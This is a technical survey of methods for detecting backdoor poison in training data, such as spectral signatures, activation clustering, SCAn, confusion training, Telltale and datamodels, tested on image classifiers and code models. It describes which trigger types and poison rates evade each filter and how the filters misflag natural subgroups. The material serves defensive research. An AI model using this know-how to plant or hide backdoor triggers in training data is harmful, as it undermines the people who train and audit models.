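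The covariance estimate has to be robust for this to work. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a theoretical example in which all the poison lies at one point, in a direction where clean data vary little. Without whitening, the poison is near the middle of the clean data along the direction of greatest variance, so removing outliers can only increase the poison's share. Ordinary whitening also fails because it uses the covariance of all the data, including the poison. Afterwards the variance is the same in every direction, so it can't be used to find the direction of the poison. Hayase and colleagues saw a similar pattern with 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger. Their method removed none of the poisoned images without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening.

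In their main comparison, they gave spectral signatures and SPECTRE the correct number of poisoned images and let each remove 1.5 times as many:

| Type of poison | Planted | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 122 |
| Striped pattern | 500 | 19 | 493 |
| Striped pattern | 125 | 0 | 123 |
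| Clean-label, made with an image generator | 250 | 47 | 250 |
| Clean-label, made with an image generator | 125 | 28 | 125 |

The clean-label results show that a group can stand out even if all its labels are correct, so correct labels would not protect a natural subgroup, such as the cats in hats, from the filter. The cats in hats might stand out less than the clean-label images did, though, because the attackers had altered those images to make them hard to classify.

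SPECTRE does not always work. Hayase and colleagues tested it on other pairs of classes, and in one attack involving dogs and cats, it removed only one of the 125 poisoned images. The attack succeeded 53% of the time without a defense and 67% of the time after filtering. The researchers suspect that in such cases the network merges the representations of poison and clean images at an earlier layer.

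### What whitening changes for small subgroups

Robust whitening helps with large natural subgroups, but the argument for this does not extend to small ones. A robust estimate tolerates a certain share of unusual points, whatever made them unusual. If the defender sets this share at 5%, the estimate can exclude 250 cats in hats just as it would exclude 250 poisoned images. The cats in hats then do not count toward the clean variance, so they still stand out after whitening. At a distance of 11σ, they would raise the variance in their direction from 1 to about 6.7, more than enough to make it the top direction if nothing else stands out. Hayase and colleagues did not test small natural subgroups like this one.

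SPECTRE also tries to identify the target label, so that the defender can filter one class instead of ten. It runs the detector on each class and picks the one with the highest average outlier score. This identified the right class for every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time. When there is an attack, filtering only the chosen class removes much less clean data. But the procedure always picks a class, so in unpoisoned data it could pick the one with the most distinctive natural subgroup.

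The defender can also keep some clean data by removing fewer examples. Hayase and colleagues varied the number of removals for three attacks and found that SPECTRE had caught nearly all the poison it would catch by the time it had removed as many images as were poisoned, so most of the extra 50% it removed was clean. Skipping those extra removals only helps a defender who has a good estimate of the amount of poison.

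### Spectral methods for code models

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi applied spectral signatures to models that predict a function's name from the code in its body. The trigger was a piece of dead code, which has no effect when the program runs. Because a name consists of several words, there were no fixed classes to filter one at a time, so they scored the whole training set together.

They found that one direction was often not enough, perhaps because a change to a program's structure affects the representation in more ways than a colored pixel does. They therefore scored each example by the length of its projection onto the top ten directions. The filter's success also depended on the representation. For one model with a fixed trigger and a poison rate of 5%, the filter found 18% of the poison when it used the encoder's average output and 97% when it used the vectors from which the model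 predicted each word.

Later researchers mostly kept the ten directions and the factor of 1.5. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether these are good choices. They poisoned a Python dataset with three kinds of trigger at rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and tried 28 filter settings on each of the nine combinations. They considered the usual settings suboptimal in six of the nine, and in five of those another setting gave a lower attack success rate after retraining. The largest drop was from 100% to 4%, for a trigger made of varying dead code at a 5% poison rate. At 10%, the best setting for the same trigger still left a success rate of 99%.

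The best number of directions depended on the poison rate. At 1%, settings with ten or more directions left an average attack success rate of 11%, compared with 98% for settings with one to three. This fits the covariance formula, since rare poison adds little variance and is less likely to affect the first few directions. At 5% and 10%, Le and colleagues recommend fewer directions, but the evidence is weak. At 5%, the average success rate was 76% with few directions and 82% with many, each with a margin of error above ten points. The defender also has to choose a setting without knowing the poison rate.

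A smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent language model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared 10 directions with 50 at a poison rate of 1%. Using 50 directions halved the attack success rate for two kinds of trigger, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. For the third, a fixed piece of code, the rate remained at 100%.

The share of the poison that a filter found was a poor predictor of whether it stopped the attack, with a rank correlation of only 0.31. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better predictor, at 0.76. A filter that finds 90% of the poison at a 10% poison rate still leaves about 1% of the data poisoned, which was enough in these experiments for a 100% attack success rate. A defender cannot calculate either measure without already knowing which examples are poison.

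The filters also removed a lot of clean code. Le and colleagues tested settings that delete 10% or 15% of the data. If the poison rate is 1%, at least 90% of the examples deleted at the 10% setting are clean, and at least 93% at the 15% setting. The quality of the models' code summaries changed little on average, but it could have dropped for one rare type of program without much effect on the average.

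They also looked at which programs the filter misclassified, and suggest that length or complexity can make clean code look like poison, which would mean a natural subgroup was causing false alarms. However, they did not compare the clean code that the filter flagged with the clean code it kept. With CodeBERT, the poisoned programs that the filter missed were longer than the ones it caught, but with CodeT5 they were shorter.

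*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) found that, in three models that write code, some poison does not separate in representation space at all.

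## Experiments on planted poison with clustering and trusted data

Chen and colleagues' activation clustering, unlike spectral signatures, uses simple rules to decide whether each class contains poison. Later methods replace these rules with a statistical test or change the training itself, often using a set of trusted data.

### How activation clustering divides a class

The method has five steps:

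1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of its last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by class.
4. Reduce them to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of each other. Distances are less informative when there are thousands of dimensions.
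5. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centers so that examples lie as close as possible to the nearer one.

Chen and colleagues use k-means to split each class into two clusters, expecting any poison to form its own cluster. K-means returns two clusters even when a class contains no poison. It is designed to find the split that most reduces the squared distances between points and their cluster centers. If a class is a single bell-shaped cloud with variance σ² in every direction, a cut down the middle lowers the average squared distance by about 0.64σ². Separating the 250 cats in hats, which are 5% of their class, lowers it by 0.05 × 0.95 × D², where D is the distance between their average and that of the other cats. If D is 11σ, the reduction is 5.7σ², and k-means would separate the cats in hats. If D is 3σ, the reduction is only 0.43σ², and k-means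 would cut the class roughly in half instead. The same calculation applies to 250 cats with squares.

### Three rules for judging a cluster

There are always two clusters, so the verdict depends on the rule the defender applies to them. Chen and colleagues propose three rules, which differ in how they would treat the cats in hats.

The simplest rule compares the sizes of the clusters. In ten classes without poison, the smaller cluster held between 30% and 47% of the examples. With poison, one cluster held nearly all the poison and the other nearly all the clean data. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class, for example, would therefore treat any cluster with less than 20% of the class as poison. If the cats in hats form their own cluster, it holds 5% of the class, so the defender would treat them as poison too. A limit below 5% would keep them in the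 data, but it would also keep 250 images with squares.

The second rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. The score is the average over the class of

(b − a) / max(a, b).

The score is close to 1 for two tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Chen and colleagues suggest treating the smaller cluster as poison if the score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. A cluster of cats in hats that lies 11σ from the other cats would score well above that, so this rule would also treat it as poison.

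Even for planted poison, no silhouette score threshold perfectly separated poisoned classes from clean ones. The ten classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 without poison and between 0.09 and 0.33 with it. One class, traffic warning signs, scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

The third rule, exclusionary reclassification, depends on the content of the examples. The defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the cluster's examples. The score is the number of examples that receive their given label, divided by the number that receive the most common other label. The rule treats a score below 1 as poison. Stamped cars labeled "cat" score below 1 because a model trained without the trigger classifies them as cars.

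This rule would usually not flag the cats in hats as poison. If the new model recognizes 200 of them as cats and classifies 30 as dogs, the score is 6.7. But if the hats hide the ears and the model recognizes only 90 while classifying 120 as dogs, the score is 0.75 and the cluster counts as poison. The rule misses clean-label poison if the model can still recognize the stamped cats. In effect, it checks whether the labels fit the pictures, as Manoj and Blum's filter does.

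Chen and colleagues found that exclusionary reclassification was the most accurate of the three methods. Poisoned classes scored between 0 and 0.13, and unpoisoned classes scored at least 3.5. Leaving real data out of training can make it hard to recognize, as happened with the handwritten digit 5, an unpoisoned class. The new model labeled only 57% of the excluded images correctly, but no single wrong digit was common enough to bring the score near 1.

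A false alarm can do more damage than losing some images. To repair a poisoned model quickly, Chen and colleagues relabel the poison with the class it seems to come from and continue training. This took 14 passes through the relabeled examples, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. Applying this repair to the cats that looked like dogs would train the model on 250 real cats labeled "dog".

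Chen and colleagues also provide summaries that let a person check a cluster before acting. For images, the summaries are a mosaic and an average picture. In a set of film reviews, the most typical words in one cluster of 479 reviews labeled negative included "good", "fun" and the planted signature "travelerthehorse". A mosaic of the cats in hats would show correctly labeled cats and no sign of tampering, but an attacker could still have chosen hats as the trigger.

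### Classes made of several populations

In the original tests, activation clustering put 99.97% of the images of handwritten digits in the correct group when 10% of each class was poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Activation clustering made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison, or on the film reviews with 10%.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether natural variation within a class could mislead the method. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and planted images of other digits in it. They also planted stop signs and speed limit signs among the warning signs, a class that includes signs for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights. The method still put at least 99.9% of the examples in the correct group.

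They suggest that this works because training requires the network to tell the poison's original class from the target class, but not to tell 7s from 8s if both have the same label. A plot of the activations supports this, showing the poison close to real images of the digits it came from, and the 7s, 8s and 9s much less separated from each other. But networks can also separate subgroups that share a label, as they did with the colored patches in Sohoni and colleagues' skin images.

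These tests used large populations and a lot of poison (15% of the merged class in one experiment and 30% of the warning signs in another). They do not show how the method treats a natural subgroup that makes up 5% of its class. Without poison, the merged class split 30% to 70%, about what we would expect if k-means had separated one digit from the other two. Chen and colleagues do not report which images were in each cluster. Other researchers have since used the size rule with a limit of 35%, which would have removed the smaller cluster from this unpoisoned class.

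Activation clustering can also fail to separate poison. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, give the example of a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. They describe a method by Xiang and colleagues that handles this case by letting a statistical model choose the number of clusters, then blurring the images. Blurring destroys a one-pixel trigger, so the network classifies the poison by its real content again. A hat would mostly remain visible after blurring, so cats in hats should pass this test, but so would poison with a large trigger.

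### Separating identity from ordinary variation

An attacker can also deliberately make poison overlap with clean data. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, introduced an attack in which the trigger works only on certain images. In the running example, the attacker would stamp squares on cars and label them "cat", but also stamp squares on some horses and ships and leave their labels correct. The network then has to learn that a square means "cat" only on a car. The representation of a stamped car therefore depends less on the square alone and becomes hard to distinguish from that of a real cat.

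Tang and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs with 43 classes. To catch 95% of the poisoned classes, activation clustering had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes. Against ordinary attacks, it reached the same detection rate without flagging any clean classes.

Their own method, the statistical contamination analyzer or SCAn, uses information from all classes to judge each one. It treats a representation r as the sum of two parts,

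r = μ + e,

where μ is the identity of the class and e is variation such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that this variation has the same distribution in every class. A smile, for instance, should change the representation of one person's face in much the same way as another's.

SCAn estimates the two parts from a trusted set with expectation-maximization. It splits each representation into its parts using the current estimate of how much identities and variation differ, uses those parts to improve the estimate, and repeats. In tests, a trusted set 0.3% the size of the dataset was enough for this, and the method tolerated some poison in that set.

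SCAn then fits each class in the training data in two ways, once as a single group and once as two groups with different identities but the same variation. To find the two groups, it assigns the images at random, computes the average of each group, reassigns the images according to these averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The improvement from using two groups is

J = Σ [ (r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μ<sub>g</sub>)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ<sub>g</sub>) ],

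where the sum runs over the images in the class, μ<sub>g</sub> is the average of an image's group, and S is the covariance of the shared variation. Multiplying by S⁻¹ makes a difference count for less if it lies in a direction where images ordinarily vary a lot.

Two groups always fit at least as well as one, so SCAn compares J with its median over all classes. It flags a class whose J, after rescaling, differs from the median by more than about 7.4 times the typical spread. On the traffic signs, this test caught 95% of the classes poisoned with the new attack and flagged only 0.15% of the clean ones.

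### Which subgroups still look like a second identity

The earlier example with indoor cats shows how modeling shared variation helps. For two groups that make up shares ε and 1 − ε of a class of n images,

J = nε(1 − ε)d²,

where d is the distance between their averages, measured in units of the shared variation. The class had 5,000 images, of which 1,500 showed cats indoors, 4σ from the other cats, and 100 were poison, 8σ away in another direction. If ordinary variation were just σ² in every direction, the indoor cats would give a J of 16,800 and the poison only about 6,300.

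Now suppose that dogs, birds and the other classes also include indoor pictures, in the same proportion and with the same effect on the representation. The estimate of shared variation then includes the difference between indoor and outdoor pictures, which lowers J for the indoor cats to about 3,900. Every other class has a similar J, so the cats are not unusual. J for the poison is still about 6,300, which now stands out.

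The cats in hats would not benefit in the same way because hats hardly ever appear in the other nine classes. Even if the trusted set contains hats at their natural rate, they add little to an estimate that covers all ten classes. At 11σ from the other cats, 250 cats in hats would still give a J of about 18,000, compared with 3,200 for a class that forms a single cloud, so SCAn would flag the class. A subgroup passes most easily if other classes vary in the same way, but a natural trigger usually involves a feature concentrated in one class.

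Tang and colleagues observed a mild form of this problem in MegaFace, a face photograph dataset in which each class is one person. Classes with both baby and adult pictures scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones. Growing up changes a face more than smiling does, and few of the other classes would show that change. The poisoned classes may have scored higher partly because they contained more images, since J grows with the number of images. MegaFace has only about six pictures per person, while the attacks added images equal to 2% of a training set of four million.

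SCAn's central assumption suits faces and traffic signs better than general objects. An ordinary variation within one class may not occur in others, such as cats curling up, which has no equivalent in ships. Comparing each class with the median can also hide poison when many classes are attacked. With 1% of the dataset as the trusted set, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when eight or more were under attack. Natural subgroups in many classes would likewise raise the median and make each one stand out less.

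### Training a model to forget what cats look like

Activation clustering and SCAn both examine a model after ordinary training. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that defenders should instead train a model specifically to expose poison, even if it is useless for anything else. Their method, confusion training, works as follows:

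1. Train a model on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Continue training on batches of suspect data mixed with images from a trusted set that have random wrong labels. Choose new wrong labels at every step so that the model cannot memorize them.
3. Give the mislabeled images 19 times as much weight as the suspect data.
4. Keep the suspect examples with the lowest loss and repeat the process on them. There are six rounds, and the last uses only 1% of the data.
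5. Find the classes in which the examples that the final model still labels as given form a distinct group, and flag those examples.

The loss during the second step is

(loss on suspect data + 19 × loss on mislabeled trusted data) / 20.

Wrong labels on the trusted cat images teach the model that fur, ears and whiskers do not mean "cat". The trusted set contains no red squares, so nothing in it contradicts the association between squares and "cat". The model should therefore misclassify ordinary cats but still label images with red squares "cat".

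Qi and colleagues compared this method with activation clustering and SCAn on eleven attacks against CIFAR-10, mostly at low poison rates. The table shows the average share of poison each method found in six of these attacks.

| Attack | Poison rate | Activation clustering | SCAn | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint picture blended over the image | 0.3% | 66% | 93% | 100% |
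| Clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues | 0.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Slight warping of the image | 5% | 95% | 88% | 97% |
| Trigger that works only on one class | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Blended picture, designed to avoid separation | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Activation clustering found no poison in six of the eleven attacks. SCAn missed the attack that Tang and colleagues designed it to detect, though their own tests used much more poison. Confusion training found at least 96% of the poison in each attack and flagged 0.3% to 3.5% of the clean images.

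It also works when the suspect data has no wrong labels, so it catches the clean-label poison that exclusionary reclassification would tend to miss. As with SPECTRE, however, correct labels do not prevent the cats in hats from being mistaken for poison.

### Subgroups missing from the trusted set

If the trusted set contains no hats, the wrong labels break the association between fur and "cat" but not the one between hats and "cat". The final model may then still label the cats in hats correctly, and the defender would flag them for the same reason as the squares. If the trusted set contains cats in hats, the model also sees hats with labels other than "cat", and these examples count 19 times as much.

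The usual trusted set for CIFAR-10 has 2,000 images. If 0.5% of unpoisoned images show cats in hats, a random sample of 2,000 will almost certainly include some, but a random sample of 250 has a 29% chance of including none. A trusted set may not be a random sample, however. Qi and colleagues suggest that defenders could take the photographs themselves, and a defender whose cats never wear hats would miss this subgroup no matter how many photographs they took.

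Reducing the trusted set to 250 images increased false alarms, with false positive rates ranging from 2% to 21% across the eleven attacks. Qi and colleagues explain that a small set represents the clean data less well, so the model can still fit many clean images. This is consistent with the problem of missing subgroups, but they do not report whether the flagged images had anything in common. A model retrained on the remaining data still had an accuracy above 91%, which could hide the loss of a small subgroup.

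Results on ImageNet suggest that a subgroup missing from the trusted set does not always cause false alarms. The trusted set had only about five images for each of 1,000 classes, 5,000 in total, so it must have lacked many natural subgroups. Confusion training still found at least 99.5% of the poison in three attacks and flagged only 0.1% of the clean images. Many subgroups, such as hatless cats in unusual poses, probably share enough features with the rest of their class that the wrong labels disrupt the model's predictions on them too. However, 0.1% of ImageNet is about 1,300 images, roughly the size of a whole class.

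Confusion training assumes that poison lies outside the distribution of clean data. Qi and colleagues tested this assumption with an attack that uses rotation as the trigger, with no artificial pattern. The method still found 84% of the poison, with a false positive rate of 2.8%. But clean photographs can be rotated too. If one contributor's scans were all tilted and mostly showed cats, and the trusted set had no tilted pictures, the method could flag those scans for the same reason.

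### Loss curves instead of a trusted set

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Telltale, a method that needs no trusted data. It tracks the loss on each training example over time. The theory is that a model learns the backdoor as a separate task from the ordinary one, so the losses on poisoned and clean examples fluctuate differently.

Telltale records each example's loss after every pass through the data and discards the values recorded before the model has mostly finished learning. A small neural network compresses the remaining curve to reduce noise. A Fourier transform then describes the compressed curve as a sum of waves, which makes differences in how the curves fluctuate easier to detect. DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions, then searches for examples that lie apart from the rest.

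Unlike k-means, DBSCAN does not have to divide the data into two clusters, which matters because most datasets are probably clean. With DBSCAN, Telltale flagged 1.24% of clean CIFAR-10. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with k-means, Telltale flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

Telltale found between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poison in four dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, and flagged at most 0.23% of the clean examples. In tests on sound recordings, text, and a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, it found at least 94.6% of the poison and flagged at most 0.38% of the clean examples.

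Telltale's advantage over confusion training was largest for *Narcissus*, the clean-label attack that needs only 25 images. Telltale found 96% of them, and confusion training found 12%. Telltale also flagged about 305 clean images, a false positive rate of 0.61%. Gao and colleagues give 0.61% as the highest rate in their evaluations, but they also report 1.24% on clean data and 1.97% for an attack designed to avoid separation.

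None of the tests measured false alarms on a natural subgroup. Gao and colleagues used datasets with classes of very different sizes, such as traffic signs with 250 to 2,250 images per class, and Telltale performed well on them. But a rare class has its own label, while a natural subgroup such as cats in hats shares its label with thousands of other cats.

Telltale could misclassify such a subgroup from its loss curves in two ways. If the model learns to rely on hats, the losses on these cats may behave like those on images with an easily learned trigger. If the hats make the cats hard to recognize, the losses may stay high, as they did for the *Narcissus* images.

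Gao and colleagues examined the clean images that Telltale wrongly flagged in two of their experiments, 104 in one and 113 in the other. The trained model misclassified about 59% of these images, and the researchers conclude that most resembled noise. Some could instead have belonged to rare but legitimate subgroups that the model had not learned well. Testing this would require looking for features the images share and checking whether Telltale flags other clean images with those features unusually often.

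## Experiments on planted poison with datamodels

Methods based on spectral signatures, clustering and loss curves try to detect signs that a network processes poison differently. Datamodels instead measure how much including each training example changes a model's output on other images. Khaddaj and colleagues used them to search for groups of examples that strongly reinforce each other, as images with the same trigger do. Images in a natural subgroup, such as cats in hats, can reinforce each other in the same way.

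### Predicting an output from the training set

A datamodel predicts how a newly trained network would classify one particular image, using only a list of the examples in the network's training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fitted one for every image in CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of the training set, for instance half of it.
2. Train a network from scratch on that subset.
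3. Record the network's margin on the image, which is its output for the image's label minus its highest output for any other label. A positive margin means that the network assigns the label.
4. Repeat this with many other subsets.
5. Fit a linear function that predicts the margin from which examples were in the subset.

The result is one weight for each training example:

predicted margin = w<sub>0</sub> + sum of the weights w<sub>i</sub> of all examples i in the subset.

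If an image of a cat in a hat has a weight of 0.02 in the datamodel for another image, adding it to the training data should raise the margin on that other image by about 0.02. The datamodel for a training image is fit only on subsets that exclude that image. The fit also penalizes large weights, which sets many of them to zero. Datamodels fit with this penalty on 10,000 networks gave better predictions than datamodels fit without it on 300,000.

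This simple formula predicts surprisingly well. On new random subsets, predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues also deleted chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, and the sum of each group's weights predicted the effect with a correlation of 0.96. A defender could therefore estimate, without retraining, how deleting the 250 cats in hats would change the margin on any image. But a datamodel describes what a training procedure does on average, so the defender needs the training data and the procedure as well as the finished model.

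### Feature strength

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as having a red square or a hat. The feature's support is the set of training examples that have it. They then ask how the margin on such examples depends on how many others are in the training data:

g(k) = average margin on examples with the feature, for networks trained on exactly k other examples with it.

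The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Suppose images with red squares have an average margin of 1.00 when the network has trained on 120 other such images and 1.02 when it has trained on 121. The strength at 120 is then 0.02. If the images are stamped cars labeled "cat", a higher margin means the network is more confident in "cat", so strength measures how much the backdoor grows with each added image. For real cats in hats, a higher margin means the network recognizes them better.

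The researchers stamped small red squares on some CIFAR-10 images and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. The margin on stamped images rose with the number of stamped images in the training subset, while the margin on clean images stayed the same.

Their method assumes that the trigger is stronger than every other feature that has equally many examples in the dataset. This must hold when a subset contains the expected number of those examples, which is 125 if 250 images are poisoned and each subset is half the dataset.

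They justify the assumption by what an attacker needs. The trigger should have little effect when the training data contains no poison, so g(0) is low, and the attack should work when all the poison is present, so g is high there. This means g must rise steeply somewhere in between. The argument does not show that the rise happens at 125, which mattered in one of the experiments.

### Calculating strength from the weights

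Measuring strength directly requires knowing which examples have the feature. A lemma gives a shortcut that works for any candidate group:

strength ≈ average, over the examples in the group, of (mean weight of examples in the group − mean weight of examples outside it).

The second term appears because all the subsets have the same size, so including one more example with the feature means including one fewer without it. The approximation error is at most C√ε · n<sup>1/4</sup>, where ε is an upper bound on the datamodels' mean squared error, n is the training set size and C is a constant.

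The hypothetical table below shows weights for six images labeled "cat". Each row is the datamodel for one image, and the columns are the training examples that affect it.

| Margin on | Square 1 | Square 2 | Hat 1 | Hat 2 | Plain 1 | Plain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Square 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Hat 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
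| Plain 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Plain 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For the first square, the mean weight within the pair of squares is (0 + 8)/2 = 4, and the mean weight of the other four images is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, a difference of 3.5. The second square has the same difference, so the pair has a strength of 3.5. The pair of hats has a strength of 2.5, and the pair of plain cats has a strength of 0.5. A mixed pair, such as the first square and the first hat, has a strength of about −1.9.

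The squares have the higher strength here, as the method requires. But if the two hats had weights of 10 on each other rather than 6, their strength would be 4.5, and the method would pick the hats instead.

### Searching for the strongest group

Finding the strongest group of a given size means finding a block of the matrix with the largest sum, after subtracting a correction for images whose margins respond to training data in general. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this block consists of exactly the poisoned examples if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every alternative. This condition is hard to meet if any group of images counts as a feature, because replacing one of 750 poisoned images with a clean one would lower the strength by only about 0.3%. The datamodels would have to be extremely accurate to tell the two groups apart. The researchers note that one would want to limit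 which features count.

There are also too many groups to check. With 50,000 images, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and a commercial solver took several days on a simplified version of the problem. The defender doesn't know how many examples are poisoned either. The researchers therefore use a greedy search:

1. Choose a group size k, from 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 5,120.
2. Start with k random examples.
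3. Make the swap between an example in the group and one outside it that increases the sum most. Stop when no swap helps.
4. Do this from 1,000 random starts for each size.
5. Add up how often each example ends up in a final group, counting each appearance as 1/k.

The examples with the highest totals are the suspects.

Of the 15 possible starting pairs in the table above, nine lead to the squares, five to the hats and one to the plain cats. The search stops when it reaches the two hats because any single swap from there makes things worse. The hats therefore get more than half the score of the squares, even though the squares are the stronger feature. A defender who removed the top four images would delete both hat images.

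The factor of 1/k also gives small groups a lot of influence. An image in ten of the 1,000 final groups of size 10 gains 1 point from them, while an image in all 1,000 groups of size 1,280 gains only 0.78. Small sets of near-duplicate photographs might therefore score highly, though Khaddaj and colleagues do not say whether this happened.

### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

The experiments tested the method in eight settings, with 100,000 networks trained for each. The trigger was a black pixel, a small black square, or a set of three patterns. When the set was used, each poisoned training image had one of the patterns and each test image had all three. Settings 5 and 6 used Turner and colleagues' method, which distorts correctly labeled images before stamping the trigger on them. Settings 7 and 8 also used correctly labeled images, but without distortion.

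The table gives two AUROCs for each setting. For the first, the researchers used the true list of poisoned images to calculate how strongly each training image depended on them. The second is for the final scores, which a defender could compute without that list.

| Setting | Type of poison | Poison rate | Attack success rate | AUROC, dependence on poison | AUROC, final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
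| 1 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 88% | 0.999 | 0.943 |
| 2 | Dirty-label | 5% | 96% | 0.609 | 0.923* |
| 3 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 50% | 0.980 | 0.744 |
| 4 | Dirty-label | 5% | 99% | 0.977 | 0.802 |
| 5 | Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 16% | 0.999 | 0.934 |
| 6 | Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 59% | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| 7 | Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 26% | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| 8 | Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 51% | 0.983 | 0.955 |

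\* After the researchers changed the subset size.

Most of the first set of figures are close to 1, so poisoned images did depend on each other much more than clean images depended on them. The final scores were worse in every setting except setting 2, where they came from different datamodels. The scores were least accurate in setting 3.

The researchers then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in setting 2) and trained a new network. The next table compares this network's accuracy on triggered test images with the results of other defenses. Inverse self-paced learning is the algorithm behind Jin and colleagues' incompatibility defense.

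| Setting | No defense | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Inverse self-paced learning | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | – | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 3 | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 45.3% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | – | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
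| 6 | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 7 | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 77.0% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The datamodel method brought accuracy on triggered images to at least 83% in every setting and reduced the attack success rate to between 0.8% and 3.6%. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in the first six settings and lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 for datamodels.

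The datamodel method had a clear advantage only for undistorted clean-label poison, especially in setting 8. Such poison can help a network classify clean images, which violates Jin and colleagues' incompatibility assumption. The datamodel method does not need that assumption. But this poison also resembles a natural subgroup, which usually consists of clear, correctly labeled pictures that share a feature.

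SPECTRE did much worse here than in Hayase and colleagues' own tests, perhaps partly because those tests used at most 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the data.

### When more poison makes no difference

In setting 2, the attack worked 96% of the time, but the poisoned images hardly seemed to depend on each other, and the AUROC was only 0.609. The training set contained about 2,500 poisoned images, so a random half had around 1,250. The conference version by Khaddaj and colleagues plots the margin for subsets with 1,228 to 1,242 poisoned images, and the margin is flat across that range. The network had already learned the trigger as well as it was going to, so one more poisoned image made no difference and the strength was essentially zero.

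The researchers fixed this by training on random 30% subsets, which contain about 750 poisoned images. The trigger's strength was much higher with these subsets, and the AUROC rose to 0.993. This fits the suggestion by Ilyas and colleagues that, in unpoisoned data, smaller subsets seem to reveal relationships that depend on larger groups of examples. A 50% subset keeps so many members of a large group that no single one matters much.

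Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would see only a list of scores and could not tell from it that the strongest feature was missing. The defender also could not infer the problem from the poison rate alone, since setting 4 had the same rate and a higher attack success rate but an AUROC of 0.977. The defender could try several subset sizes, but each one requires training a new set of networks and may highlight a different natural subgroup.

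### Is the trigger the strongest feature?

The high AUROCs in seven settings show that poisoned images depend on the poison more than clean images do. Khaddaj and colleagues take this as evidence that the trigger was the strongest feature, but some natural group could depend on its own members even more strongly. The researchers did not report a direct test, which would calculate the strength of natural features, such as antlers or a certain kind of truck, in groups of the same size. The final scores ranked most of the poison highly, which is indirect evidence that the trigger was usually among the strongest features.

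The researchers anticipate the objection that a natural feature might be stronger than the planted trigger. They reply that the natural feature would then make a more effective trigger itself, so a defense would have no reason to single out the planted one.

This makes sense for a defender who only cares whether someone could manipulate the model. If putting a hat on a horse makes the model classify it as a cat, that is a weakness whether or not anyone planted it. But the reply amounts to admitting that the method detects strong features rather than poison. The defender can't use it to determine whether an attack took place, and it may flag legitimate data for deletion. For a natural trigger, adding pictures of horses and dogs in hats might be better than deleting the cats in hats.

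The researchers give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature. Adding one more photograph of the breed quickly improves accuracy on similar photographs, as training data should. If the breed were the strongest feature in an unpoisoned dataset, the method would give its photographs high scores.

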